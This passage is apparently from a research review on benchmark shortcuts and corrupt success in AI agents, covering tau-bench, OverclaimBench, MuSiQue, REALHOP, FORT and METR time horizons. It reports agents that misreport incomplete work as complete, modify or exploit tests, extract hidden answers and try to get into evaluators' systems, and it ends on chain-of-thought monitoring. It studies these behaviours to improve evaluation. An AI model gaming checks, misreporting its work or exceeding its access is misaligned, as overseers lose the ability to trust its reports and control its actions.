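An agent can also reach the right end state while breaking the rules for getting there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They tested three models on τ-bench and added six yes-or-no checks to its ordinary score:

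U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

U is 1 if τ-bench passes the run and 0 otherwise. Each I is 1 if the agent met one further requirement:

- I_pc: its actions followed the company's policy.
- I_pf: it described the policy accurately.
- I_ec: its account of its actions matched what it did.
- I_df: it reported data accurately.
- I_intent: it respected the customer's wishes.
- I_qf: it answered the customer's questions.

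A single failure reduces U′ to zero. The table shows the share of runs that passed before and after adding these checks:

| Model | Retail, before | Retail, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original retail score but scored below it after the checks.

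Many of these violations did not involve a skipped hop. For example, an agent can take every required step and still misquote the refund policy to the customer. In the airline cases that Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand, forbidden actions and false accounts of actions made up about 54% of GPT-5's violations, 39% of Mistral's and 33% of Kimi's. The rest were mostly misstatements of policy or data. An auditor interested in shortcuts should report these categories separately.

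GPT-5 was also the judge, including for its own runs. The manual review confirmed at least 93.8% of the airline cases GPT-5 had flagged for each model, but that doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate on τ², a related benchmark. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But one rule forbade writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and the model broke it in 128 of its 140 runs overall. The 83% may therefore largely reflect violations of this message-format rule, which it would be misleading to equate with failing to get a customer's confirmation.

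OverclaimBench gives more direct evidence of skipped steps. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files for purposes such as a security audit or a software team's planning brief. A program counted a file as opened if the agent received at least one line found only in that file. This is a lenient standard, and the files were small enough for each model to read in full. Yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened.

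Agents explicitly claimed that 52.8% of the incomplete reviews were complete, and they didn't mention that another 27.5% were incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but it didn't make agents more honest about the incomplete ones.

Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. This is strong evidence that reading those lines was a necessary hop. Opening the files did not always mean reading them in full, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the text.

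Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claim didn't cause the difference. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew about the gaps.

The two-in-three rate applies to demanding reviews and shouldn't be extended to all agent work. OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues made them large and complicated partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior.

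### Reviewing transcripts or building in checks

Reading transcripts is the best way to find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a settings file. A transcript can also show whether the agent used what it found.

But reviewers miss signs of cheating, especially in long runs. When Kouremetis and colleagues checked several hundred runs by hand, they found that their language-model judge overlooked such signs in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers therefore need to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, which slows them down. It also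 notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research group METR.

Checks built into the environment work on every run without anyone having to notice a problem. Some agents tried to change the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, but this never worked in CAISI's runs because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration mistake made the task impossible, and the agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

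Built-in checks stop only the shortcuts their designers thought of, and they can block legitimate work. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install necessary software, and some agents used it to look up the finished repairs. Cutting off access would have prevented this but could have made some tasks impossible. A warning in the instructions is easier to add, but eight of the 22 models Dreadnode tested still passed some tasks by cheating when given the severe warning.

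Auditors can also apply automatic checks after a run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rerun the grader on the saved output, trace the answer's values back to the agent's work, compare the agent's claim of success with the new grade, and repeat the task five times. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench.

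Most of the other passes failed on fixed rules, without a language model's judgment. But failing doesn't necessarily mean that the agent took a shortcut. A pass also fails if the auditor can't rerun the grader, or if repeated runs give different results, which was the main cause on Terminal-Bench. An invented value can also look legitimate in the tracing if the agent's own program prints it.

For most benchmarks, it makes sense to start with the easy checks. Designers can keep answers and tests out of the agent's reach, restore the tests before grading, and log which files the agent reads. Reviewers can then concentrate on passing runs whose logs show no sign of a required step. If a run used a shortcut, the auditor should block that shortcut and run the task again, as with leaked answers.

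## Rebuilding a benchmark so that every hop counts

The owner of a benchmark can discard an item that fails an audit, repair it, or keep it and narrow the claim about what it measures. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the item. Better distractors could repair the question about the bonobo but not the one about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, so a test of combining facts has to drop the second question. When a question is answered using the live web and nobody can control the evidence, the best option may be to keep it and report that the score measures finding answers rather than combining facts.

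Discarding questions that have shortcuts is easy, but it can shrink a benchmark drastically. Only 27% of the HotpotQA bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand needed both hops, so a strict auditor would discard nearly three quarters of them. Discarding can also skew the benchmark. If the auditor drops every question that one model solves by a shortcut, a larger share of the remaining questions will be ones the model fails for other reasons, such as bad wording or a wrong answer key.

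### Composing questions from single hops

Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts during construction. They built MuSiQue from single-hop questions in five existing datasets:

1. Remove questions that are probably faulty, such as those that none of five trained models could answer.
2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that the other question mentions. The two questions must rely on different passages.
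3. Drop the pairs that a model can solve without connecting them.
4. Join the surviving pairs into structures of two to four hops.
5. Keep the training questions from sharing any single-hop question, answer or passage with the test questions.
6. Add distractors to bring the total to 20 passages.
7. Pay crowd workers to check the links and write each structure as one natural question.

Step 3 is the disconnection filter. One MuSiQue question asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Its opening question is who that president was (Sam Nujoma), and its follow-up is who succeeded Sam Nujoma. The team tested each opening question by having two models answer it without any passage, and kept the question if the models' average F1 was below 0.5 out of 1.

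To test a follow-up, they masked the linking name, leaving only "who succeeded" and a blank, and gave the models the right passage with nine distractors. They kept the follow-up if the models' average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did not reliably pick out the supporting passage.

Only 26.5% of the follow-ups passed, compared with 74.5% of the opening questions. When the team repeated the test on the finished validation questions with newly trained models, 79.0% of the follow-ups and 87.7% of the opening questions passed. The filter removed most of the disconnected pairs, but about a fifth of the remaining follow-ups still had a shortcut that a new model could use.

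To isolate the filter's effect, the team also built a version of the dataset without it. On that version, a model that read one passage scored 59.2 F1 and a model that read them all scored 60.6. With the filter, they scored 32.0 and 42.3. Both scores fell, but more importantly, the gap between them grew from 1.4 points to 10.3, so reading the other passages now made a difference. Part of the change may be due to wording, since a language model worded the unfiltered questions and people worded the filtered ones.

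Other steps mattered as much. With a random split into training and test sets, the one-passage model scored 85.1 because the same single-hop questions appeared in both sets. When the team drew distractors from all of Wikipedia, a model that wasn't given the question could still pick out the supporting passages with an F1 of 66.4 out of 100, evidently because they looked different from ordinary passages. The team removed this cue by drawing distractors from passages that support other questions, and its F1 fell to zero.

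A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, whose passages lack the answer to one hop. A model earns credit only if it recognizes which of the two is answerable. The one-passage model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 under this rule, while the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

Even so, current models have a BNR of only 27.4% on MuSiQue. One reason may be that the filter was incomplete. The team stated that a model should be unable to answer any of the single-hop questions without passages, but they enforced this only for opening questions, so they may never have tested the last question in a chain. For example, once a model works out that Billy Giles died in Northern Ireland, it can name the pound as the currency there without a passage.

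### Adding passages that punish a shortcut

Repairing an existing benchmark is often easier than composing a new one. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, kept HotpotQA's questions and changed the distractors. They had found a shortcut past the first hop in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A solver can look for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" and copy "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father.

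Their method, AddDoc, copies the passage that contains the answer and swaps the answer for a similar one, here "World's Best Defender". It then replaces the bridge entity with an unrelated title so that the copy doesn't support a second valid answer. This leaves a solver that only matches words with two candidate answers.

The swap could create a new cue, because the borrowed title would appear nowhere else among the passages. Jiang and Bansal therefore also added the real passage with that title. They kept this precaution in case later models exploited the cue, though their own models did not seem to.

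A standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67 on the altered questions. Training on similar alterations raised it to 37.65. When the model also learned to identify the supporting sentences, it reached 44.65, close to its 45.12 on ordinary questions. It may have learned to follow both hops or to recognize fake passages. To tell which from more than the scores, an auditor would need to delete or change the evidence for each hop.

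Forged passages can be easy to recognize. In one example, AddDoc turns an article about Tata Consultancy Services into one about "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company based in "Delhi, Maharashtra". That location doesn't exist, because Maharashtra is the state that contains Mumbai, not Delhi.

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that such a passage is also weak because it stands alone and doesn't lead to another passage. They report that large language models tend to ignore misleading word matches of this kind. The distractors in their Plausible Distractors dataset instead form a complete but wrong chain of evidence that competes with the correct one.

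One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes created the remake. Two generated passages describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game from Atari, and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered correctly without these passages but chose Fields when they were added. To avoid this mistake, a solver has to use the developer's name. Adding such passages reduced F1 by up to 45% in relative terms across the models tested.

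Bhuiya and colleagues write a competing chain by splitting the question into two, changing one detail, and having GPT-4 write passages that fit the changed version. This can accidentally create a second right answer. For a question about the arena where a hockey team played its home games, they changed "home" to "playoff" and generated passages about a different arena. But teams play some playoff games at home, so a careful reader could defend either arena.

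Bhuiya and colleagues checked all 132 items in which they had changed an ordinary word and discarded 13 that contained contradictions. They also checked a sample of 100 of the 547 items in which they had changed a name and found no contradictions, which suggests that fewer than about 3% of those items contain one.

*FalseCoTQA* (2025) also adds false chains, based on known facts. Yun and colleagues combine invented entities with false chains that diverge from the intended chain at different hops. Varying the hop matters because a chain that goes wrong at the first hop mostly tests that hop, and a solver that gets past it may be able to guess the rest.

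### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

Tao and colleagues combine these ideas in REALHOP and add a rule about when to measure. Their example asks which museum displays the manuscript written by a man's son. The intended chain goes from the man to his son, then to the manuscript and the museum. They rebuild it as follows:

1. **Rename the entities.** The man changes from Alan Reed to Evan Hale, his son's manuscript from *River Notes* to *Winter Letters*, and the museum from North Museum to Harbor Museum. A model can't remember where a nonexistent manuscript is on display.
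2. **Split some relations into premises.** The text no longer states that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*. One sentence lists the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another names Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The solver needs both, although they still count as one hop.
3. **Add competing chains.** Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A solver that only looks for a manuscript in a museum now has two answers.
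4. **Place the text.** The new evidence goes into the passages that held the original evidence, and the competing facts go into other suitable passages. The original text stays in order around them, and a record shows where each fact is.
5. **Check it.** Programs look for missing facts and damaged text. A separate review looks for unclear references and unintended right answers. Tao and colleagues remove faulty competing chains, and drop the whole item if too few remain.
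6. **Freeze the dataset, then measure.** Only after the items are final do models answer them with and without each hop's evidence.

With the nephew in the text, a solver needs the family relation to answer the question, but still doesn't need the authorship. If the auditor deletes the sentence saying that Evan's son Liam wrote *Winter Letters*, the solver could rule out the nephew's manuscript and choose Harbor Museum as the only one left. REALHOP therefore builds competing chains for every hop. For the authorship hop, it might add another manuscript that Liam translated, displayed in a third museum.

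These are "strict" chains, in which only the relation under test is wrong. In "flexible" chains, the error may instead come at a later hop, for example with a museum that stores a manuscript but does not display it. A very patient solver could still sometimes find the answer by elimination, so competing chains don't always make a hop logically necessary.

Freezing the dataset first prevents selection bias. If Tao and colleagues had kept only the items that their three models failed after a deletion, BNR would have been close to 100% for those models by construction. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, and another model might have done much better on the same items. WebDetective, which masks names in a copy of Wikipedia, did select its questions by one model's failures, so its necessity checks are weaker evidence about other models.

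### What the rebuilding achieved

On 790 pairs of original and rebuilt MuSiQue questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With full evidence, the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. When they were wrong, they gave the exact answer at the end of a competing chain 64% to 70% of the time, so these chains were evidently misleading them as intended.

Two checks support the result. Among questions that each model got right in both versions, BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points.

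The matched controls matter more because they show that some of the 94.4% reflects general fragility. Deleting background text made 7% to 10% of the correct answers wrong on the rebuilt questions, compared with 2% to 3% on the originals. Subtracting these losses leaves an effect of about 84 to 87 points on the rebuilt questions, still around four times the 21 to 23 points on the originals.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt a smaller set in stages to see what each part contributed. They started with 80 questions and removed seven faulty ones. The table gives averages in percent for six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and for the three current models:

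| Version | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten evidence, no competing chains | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the evidence added about 35 points of BNR. This stage both renames entities and splits relations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking memory. Adding either flexible or strict competing chains then raised BNR by nearly 30 points, and using both added a few more. With only 73 questions, the difference between flexible and strict chains could easily be due to chance, as could the few points gained by using both, but the two large gains are much too big to be.

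### Harder is not the same as more diagnostic

A benchmark is more diagnostic if a correct answer is better evidence that the solver needed the intended steps. Lower accuracy doesn't establish this. In the staged experiment, rewriting the evidence lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points but more than doubled their BNR, which made a correct answer much stronger evidence that the solver needed those steps.

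A harder benchmark can also have a lower BNR. In the earlier audit, the current models averaged 63.8% accuracy on FalseCoTQA and 87.8% on Plausible Distractors, but BNR was 43.5% on FalseCoTQA and 48.9% on Plausible Distractors. The two datasets draw on different source questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of false chain. It does show that ranking benchmarks by difficulty can give the wrong order.

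BNR should also be reported with accuracy because it can be high even when a model answers few questions correctly. Tao and colleagues built a set of 216 questions over long documents, on which BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1%. Qwen 3.7 Max answered only 26.9% of them correctly, so its BNR is based on about 58 questions. A high BNR also doesn't show why the model failed the other 158. It might not have found the evidence, or it might have chosen a competing chain or lost track of a long input.

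Random mistakes can raise BNR too, and only the control runs reveal them, so a benchmark should report accuracy, BNR and control losses together.

### Repairing search questions with an adversary

FORT changes the question, because nobody can insert competing chains into the live web. Deng and colleagues start from an obscure entity in Wikidata, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page. They build a graph of facts about it from different sources, including web pages, academic search and maps.

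They also derive facts that no single page is likely to state. If one record shows that an artist performed at a venue and another shows that a second artist performed there, the question can include the fact that both performed at the same venue. A language model then chooses clues that are individually weak but together identify the answer, hides the intermediate names, and replaces exact values with vaguer ones.

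Next, a strong search agent attempts each draft. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, Deng and colleagues treat the draft as prone to shortcuts and revise it. If the agent fails, they look for ambiguity or clues that are too vague.

In one draft, the solver had to name the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. The clues were that the Soviet Union had shot down the target, that the incident involved an institution with four runways, and that the digits of the film's running time added up to 10. With these clues, a solver could identify the incident, and therefore the year, almost immediately. The revision mentions only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and gives the digit sum only as a multiple of 5.

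Revision fixed 70% of the shortcut-prone drafts. Among the shortcut-prone questions the agent solved, the average number of searches rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the answer first appeared at round 12.1 instead of 5.4. The share of questions where the model named the answer before it appeared in any search result fell only from 15.7% to 12.4%, so revision did less to reduce answering from memory. Of the drafts the agent had failed, 40% became solvable. In a sample of these successful repairs, annotators judged 90% of the answers unique, up from 72% before revision. Each draft is revised at most once, and the 30-search threshold isn't used to decide whether to keep it, so some shortcut-prone questions probably remain.

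FORT's questions do not seem to be simply harder than those in REDSearcher, another training dataset. Qwen3.5-397B answered about 60% of the questions in each correctly, but the answer first appeared at round 46.9 on average in FORT and round 18.7 in REDSearcher. The model named the answer before it appeared at similar rates, 10.7% in FORT and 11.8% in REDSearcher.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop and releases its data, code and models. One checker looks for a different entity that fits the question, and another has a strong model solve the question from scratch. If a separate solver then succeeds in too few rounds, a repair agent weakens the clues and the checks start again. The questions also include deliberate distractions that don't help identify the answer, so an auditor should leave these out when counting required hops.

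### Whether the repaired questions train better agents

Deng and colleagues trained models on 40,000 recorded runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro successfully searched for answers to FORT questions. The largest, built on Qwen3.6-35B, scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 62.9% for the original model. Part of the gap may come from context management, a procedure that restarts a search when the agent runs out of turns. Without it, training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points across three model sizes.

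This shows that the training helped, but not that shortcut resistance was the reason. The models learned from a much stronger agent, and that might have helped with any reasonable questions. A more controlled experiment used four sets of 3,000 runs, with the same teacher, search tools, base model and training method:

| Source of the runs | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appeared | BrowseComp score after training |
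|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7% |
| Open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7% |
| Open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9% |

Longer runs account for five points of improvement, and FORT adds 3.2 points at the same run length. With 1,266 questions and one test run, each score is accurate to within about 2.7 points, so the 3.2-point advantage is suggestive but could be partly due to chance. The datasets' questions also differed in subject and style, which Deng and colleagues could not match.

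They also trained a small model on questions built with fewer safeguards. Its BrowseComp score fell from 61.9% with all the safeguards to 58.1% without three of them and 54.9% without any. But removing the safeguards also shortened the average successful search from about 92 calls to 31, which could explain much of the decline.

Comparisons with other teams' agents are the least controlled. FORT's agent scored 77.2% and REDSearcher's scored 57.4% with the same base model, but the two teams used different amounts and kinds of training data. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fully controlled comparison between systems isn't feasible because most developers don't disclose enough.

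BrowseComp is also a poor test of whether the training reduced shortcuts, since models can answer many of its questions from memory. A better test would compare the agents before and after training on questions with a high BNR, or measure how often each agent names an answer before finding it. There is moderate evidence that shortcut-resistant questions make somewhat better training data, but little evidence about whether agents trained on them take fewer shortcuts.

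### What rebuilding costs

Invented evidence may be easier to find than evidence in a natural document. In a rebuilt MuSiQue question, only the inserted sentences mention Evan Hale and the other new names, so a solver can ignore most of the original text, though the competing chains still make it choose between answers. Success on FORT's blurred questions may not carry over to ordinary requests, because few people would ask about "a certain film" released "in a certain year".

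Rebuilding also favours some kinds of question over others. When Tao and colleagues adapted REALHOP to FRAMES, they could replace names but could not change numbers or recalculate answers that depended on them. Questions that end in a calculation are therefore hard to rebuild this way, even though calculating from several retrieved facts is a natural multi-hop task.

Making questions more elaborate creates more chances for error. Two annotators checked 100 of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun in the inserted text referred to the wrong person. Tao and colleagues removed seven faulty original questions from the staged experiment. One asked which team a footballer plays for and accepted only his national team, although his club is an equally good answer, a flaw that renaming everyone in the question would not have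 fixed.

A filter also depends on the solver it uses. MuSiQue's filter used Longformer, which is a transformer, like most language models. Trivedi and colleagues worried that this had made the dataset unfairly hard for transformers, so they tested an older kind of network. It scored only 13.6 F1, well below the transformers, which eased that worry. Later models caused a larger problem because they knew many more of the facts. Using invented names will delay this problem, but once a benchmark is public, its answers can enter training data too. The builder can then generate new names and repeat the checks, which takes less work than finding new questions.

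### What a benchmark should publish about its audit

A short table can tell readers most of what they need in order to interpret a score. For the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, it might look like this:

| Entry | Rebuilt MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models must combine facts from the supplied passages |
| Questions | 430 with two hops, 244 with three, 116 with four |
| What each deletion removes | One whole supporting passage |
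| Models | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Accuracy with full evidence | 68.5% to 83.5% |
| BNR | 93.9% to 95.0% |
| Correct answers lost in matched controls | 7% to 10% |
| Human check | 98 of 100 accepted |
| Main limit | Does not test each split premise separately |

The benchmark's paper should include the date of the audit, the exact prompts, the number of runs per condition, and results for each hop position. It should also include closed-book and single-hop scores, and how many items were discarded at each stage and why. If a model was used to select questions, the paper should name it and include results from at least one unrelated model, because a low score for the selecting model is partly a result of the selection.

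Other researchers also need the deleted and control versions of each question, and the models' answers, to check the figures and repeat the audit on newer models. But publishing all of this exposes the intended chains and the answers. A sensible compromise is to release the full materials for a sample, keep the rest private, and rerun the closed-book and deletion tests on the private part before using any new model's score to support a claim about multi-hop ability.

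## What undetected shortcuts do to claims about capability and safety

People use benchmark results to support very different claims, and a shortcut doesn't bias them all in the same direction. If the claim is that an agent can do a task, a shortcut usually makes the evidence look too strong. If the claim is that the agent can't do it, the same shortcut may hide an ability that the agent has but didn't use. The table covers four common claims:

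| Claim | What a shortcut can hide | Usual error | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do this | The agent skipped the hard steps | Too much credit | Delete or change one hop's evidence |
| The agent cannot do this | The agent could have taken the steps, but tried a shortcut that failed or that the grader rejected | Too little credit | Block the shortcut and run the task again |
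| The model must write out its steps to do this | The model answered from an association, without linking any facts | Too much worry about silent reasoning | Use facts that no training document puts together |
| The agent follows the required procedure | The agent reached the right end state without a required step | Too much credit | Look for the step in the log |

### "The agent can do this"

A shortcut that every model can use raises the weakest models' scores the most. Suppose a model properly solves a share c of the questions, and a shortcut gives it the right answer on a share r of the rest. Its score is c + (1 − c)r. If r is 80%, a model that properly solves 30% of the questions scores 86%, and one that properly solves 80% scores 96%, so a 50-point difference in ability becomes a 10-point difference in scores. If the weaker model is better at exploiting the shortcut, it can rank higher.

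Tao and colleagues found scores on long documents that fit this pattern. They gave 16 models 216 multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2, then 216 rebuilt questions in the same format. The rebuilt set, REALHOP-LongBench, scatters chains of invented facts and competing chains through inputs of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 13.9 points on the source questions to 59.2 on the rebuilt ones. The team also asked the rebuilt questions three times without answer options and averaged the results. Here are six of the models, with scores in percent and ranks in brackets:

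| Model | Source, multiple choice | Rebuilt, multiple choice | Rebuilt, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 (1st) | 38.9 (15th) | 29.5 (12th) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 (2nd) | 94.4 (1st) | 82.6 (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 (joint 3rd) | 75.5 (3rd) | 64.5 (2nd) |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7 (5th) | 48.6 (14th) | 27.2 (joint 13th) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 (joint 8th) | 79.6 (2nd) | 52.6 (4th) |
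| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 (16th) | 49.5 (13th) | 26.1 (16th) |

Anyone who used the source scores to choose a model for linking facts across long documents would have picked Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it answered fewer than 30% of the rebuilt questions correctly without answer options.

### Why the new ranking doesn't explain the old one

Gemini 3.5 Flash may have come first by taking shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

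The main problem is that the two sets contain different questions. Tao and colleagues rebuilt each MuSiQue question from its original chain, but for LongBench v2 they started from fictional facts and borrowed only the style of the source question. A model could therefore do well on one set and badly on the other because they test different skills.

Three models also scored higher on the rebuilt multiple-choice questions than on the source questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 15 and Claude Opus 5 gained 24. Removing shortcuts can't raise a score by itself, so something else must have changed. The source questions may require knowledge or judgment that the rebuilt ones don't, or some source questions may have faulty answer keys.

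The source ranking was also fragile. Each model answered the source questions once, and Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the models in joint eleventh place by 8.3 points, or 18 questions. If the models' errors were independent, chance could produce a gap of up to about 9 points. The errors are probably correlated because all the models answered the same questions, so the gap that chance could produce is likely to be smaller. Even so, several places in the ranking could easily have changed on another run.

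The wrong options also aren't comparable across the two sets. On the rebuilt questions, they are the answers at the ends of the competing chains, so a model that follows a false chain finds its answer on the list. The deletion tests on the rebuilt set covered DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, so they don't show which evidence Gemini 3.5 Flash relied on in either set.

Most of the ranking held up even though the leader fell. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between the source questions and the open-ended rebuilt ones is about 0.58, or about 0.89 without Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Removing the two models that fell furthest is bound to raise the correlation, but the increase shows that they account for most of the reordering. LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events also lowered every model's score without overturning the ranking.

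The MuSiQue results are better evidence that shortcuts hide differences between models, because each rebuilt question can be compared with its original. The scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max differed by up to 2.6 points on the originals and up to 15.0 points on the rebuilt versions. When these models answered an original question correctly, they usually still did so after a hop was deleted. Six earlier models lost between 25.3 and 47.9 points on the rebuilt questions. Tao and colleagues say these losses show that the questions became harder, but not that older models had relied more on shortcuts, since nobody measured BNR for those models on this set.

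### "The agent cannot do this"

Shortcuts that lead to correct answers can only raise a score. If an agent scores 5% on a benchmark full of them, its real ability on those tasks is probably no higher, so undetected shortcuts make a low score stronger evidence of inability.

There are two exceptions. An agent may follow a shortcut to a wrong answer, as models often did with REALHOP's competing chains, even though it would have followed the right chain if told to check each relation. Or the grader may detect a successful shortcut and mark the run as a failure, which shows that the agent broke a rule but not whether it could have done the task properly.

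Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 properly, passes 20 by a shortcut and fails 40. An evaluator can report three different success rates:

- 40%, by counting the shortcut runs as failures
- 60%, by counting them as passes
- 50%, by discarding them and reporting 40 successes out of 80

The relevant success rate is the one the agent would achieve with the shortcut blocked. If it could then solve a share s of the 20 flagged tasks, that rate would be (40 + 20s)%. Counting the shortcuts as failures assumes that s is 0, and counting them as passes assumes that s is 1. Discarding the flagged tasks assumes that s is one half, the agent's success rate on the other 80 tasks. None of these assumptions is safe, because agents may use shortcuts mainly on the tasks they find hardest.

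Rerunning the flagged tasks with the shortcut blocked measures s directly. In Anthropic's rerun of flagged BrowseComp questions, s was 8 out of 11.

### How METR's estimates change with the scoring

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, has published an example of this problem. It summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

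METR normally runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

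The table shows how the treatment of such runs affects the estimates. The GPT-5.4 figures come from gentic.news, a secondary source, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from METR itself:

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | About 5.7 hours | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | Not given | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
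| Counts as success | About 13 hours | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice roughly doubles the estimate for GPT-5.4, which changes how it compares with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours under the standard scoring, so GPT-5.4 is well behind it on the lower estimate and about level on the higher one. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol grows at least 23-fold, from less than a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

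METR doesn't consider any of the three GPT-5.6 Sol figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

### Why a few runs can move the estimate so far

The time horizon is so sensitive because it depends on where a fitted curve crosses 50%. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent passes 80% of four-hour tasks. The evaluator fits a logistic curve, in which each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. The horizon then depends on how the agent does on 16-hour tasks:

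| Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9.5 hours |
| 60% | 28 hours |
| 70% | 141 hours |

If the agent passes fewer than half of the 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% within the tested range. If it passes more than half, the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the longest tasks to find the crossing point. Reclassifying a few more runs then flattens the curve only slightly but moves the crossing point a long way.

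METR's suite has few long tasks to prevent this. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. At six runs each, that makes 30 runs. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and two of the three GPT-5.6 Sol estimates are in that range.

Rescoring also deals only with shortcuts that reviewers can see. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of the collections METR draws on, have public solutions that are probably in models' training data. It is unclear how many of these tasks METR used in its time-horizon suite. If a model reproduces a memorized solution, the run may look like ordinary work and would then count as a success under all three treatments. The 11.3-hour estimate is therefore not a strict lower limit on what GPT-5.6 Sol can do without shortcuts, even though it penalizes detected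 cheating the most.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That seems a reasonable use of the evidence, though it means the judgment depends partly on benchmarks that could have shortcuts of their own.

### "The model must write out its steps to do this"

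Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This is most reliable when the model can't link two facts without writing down the intermediate result, because a plan with several linked steps should then leave traces in the text. A model that can link facts silently could work out part of a plan without a monitor seeing it.

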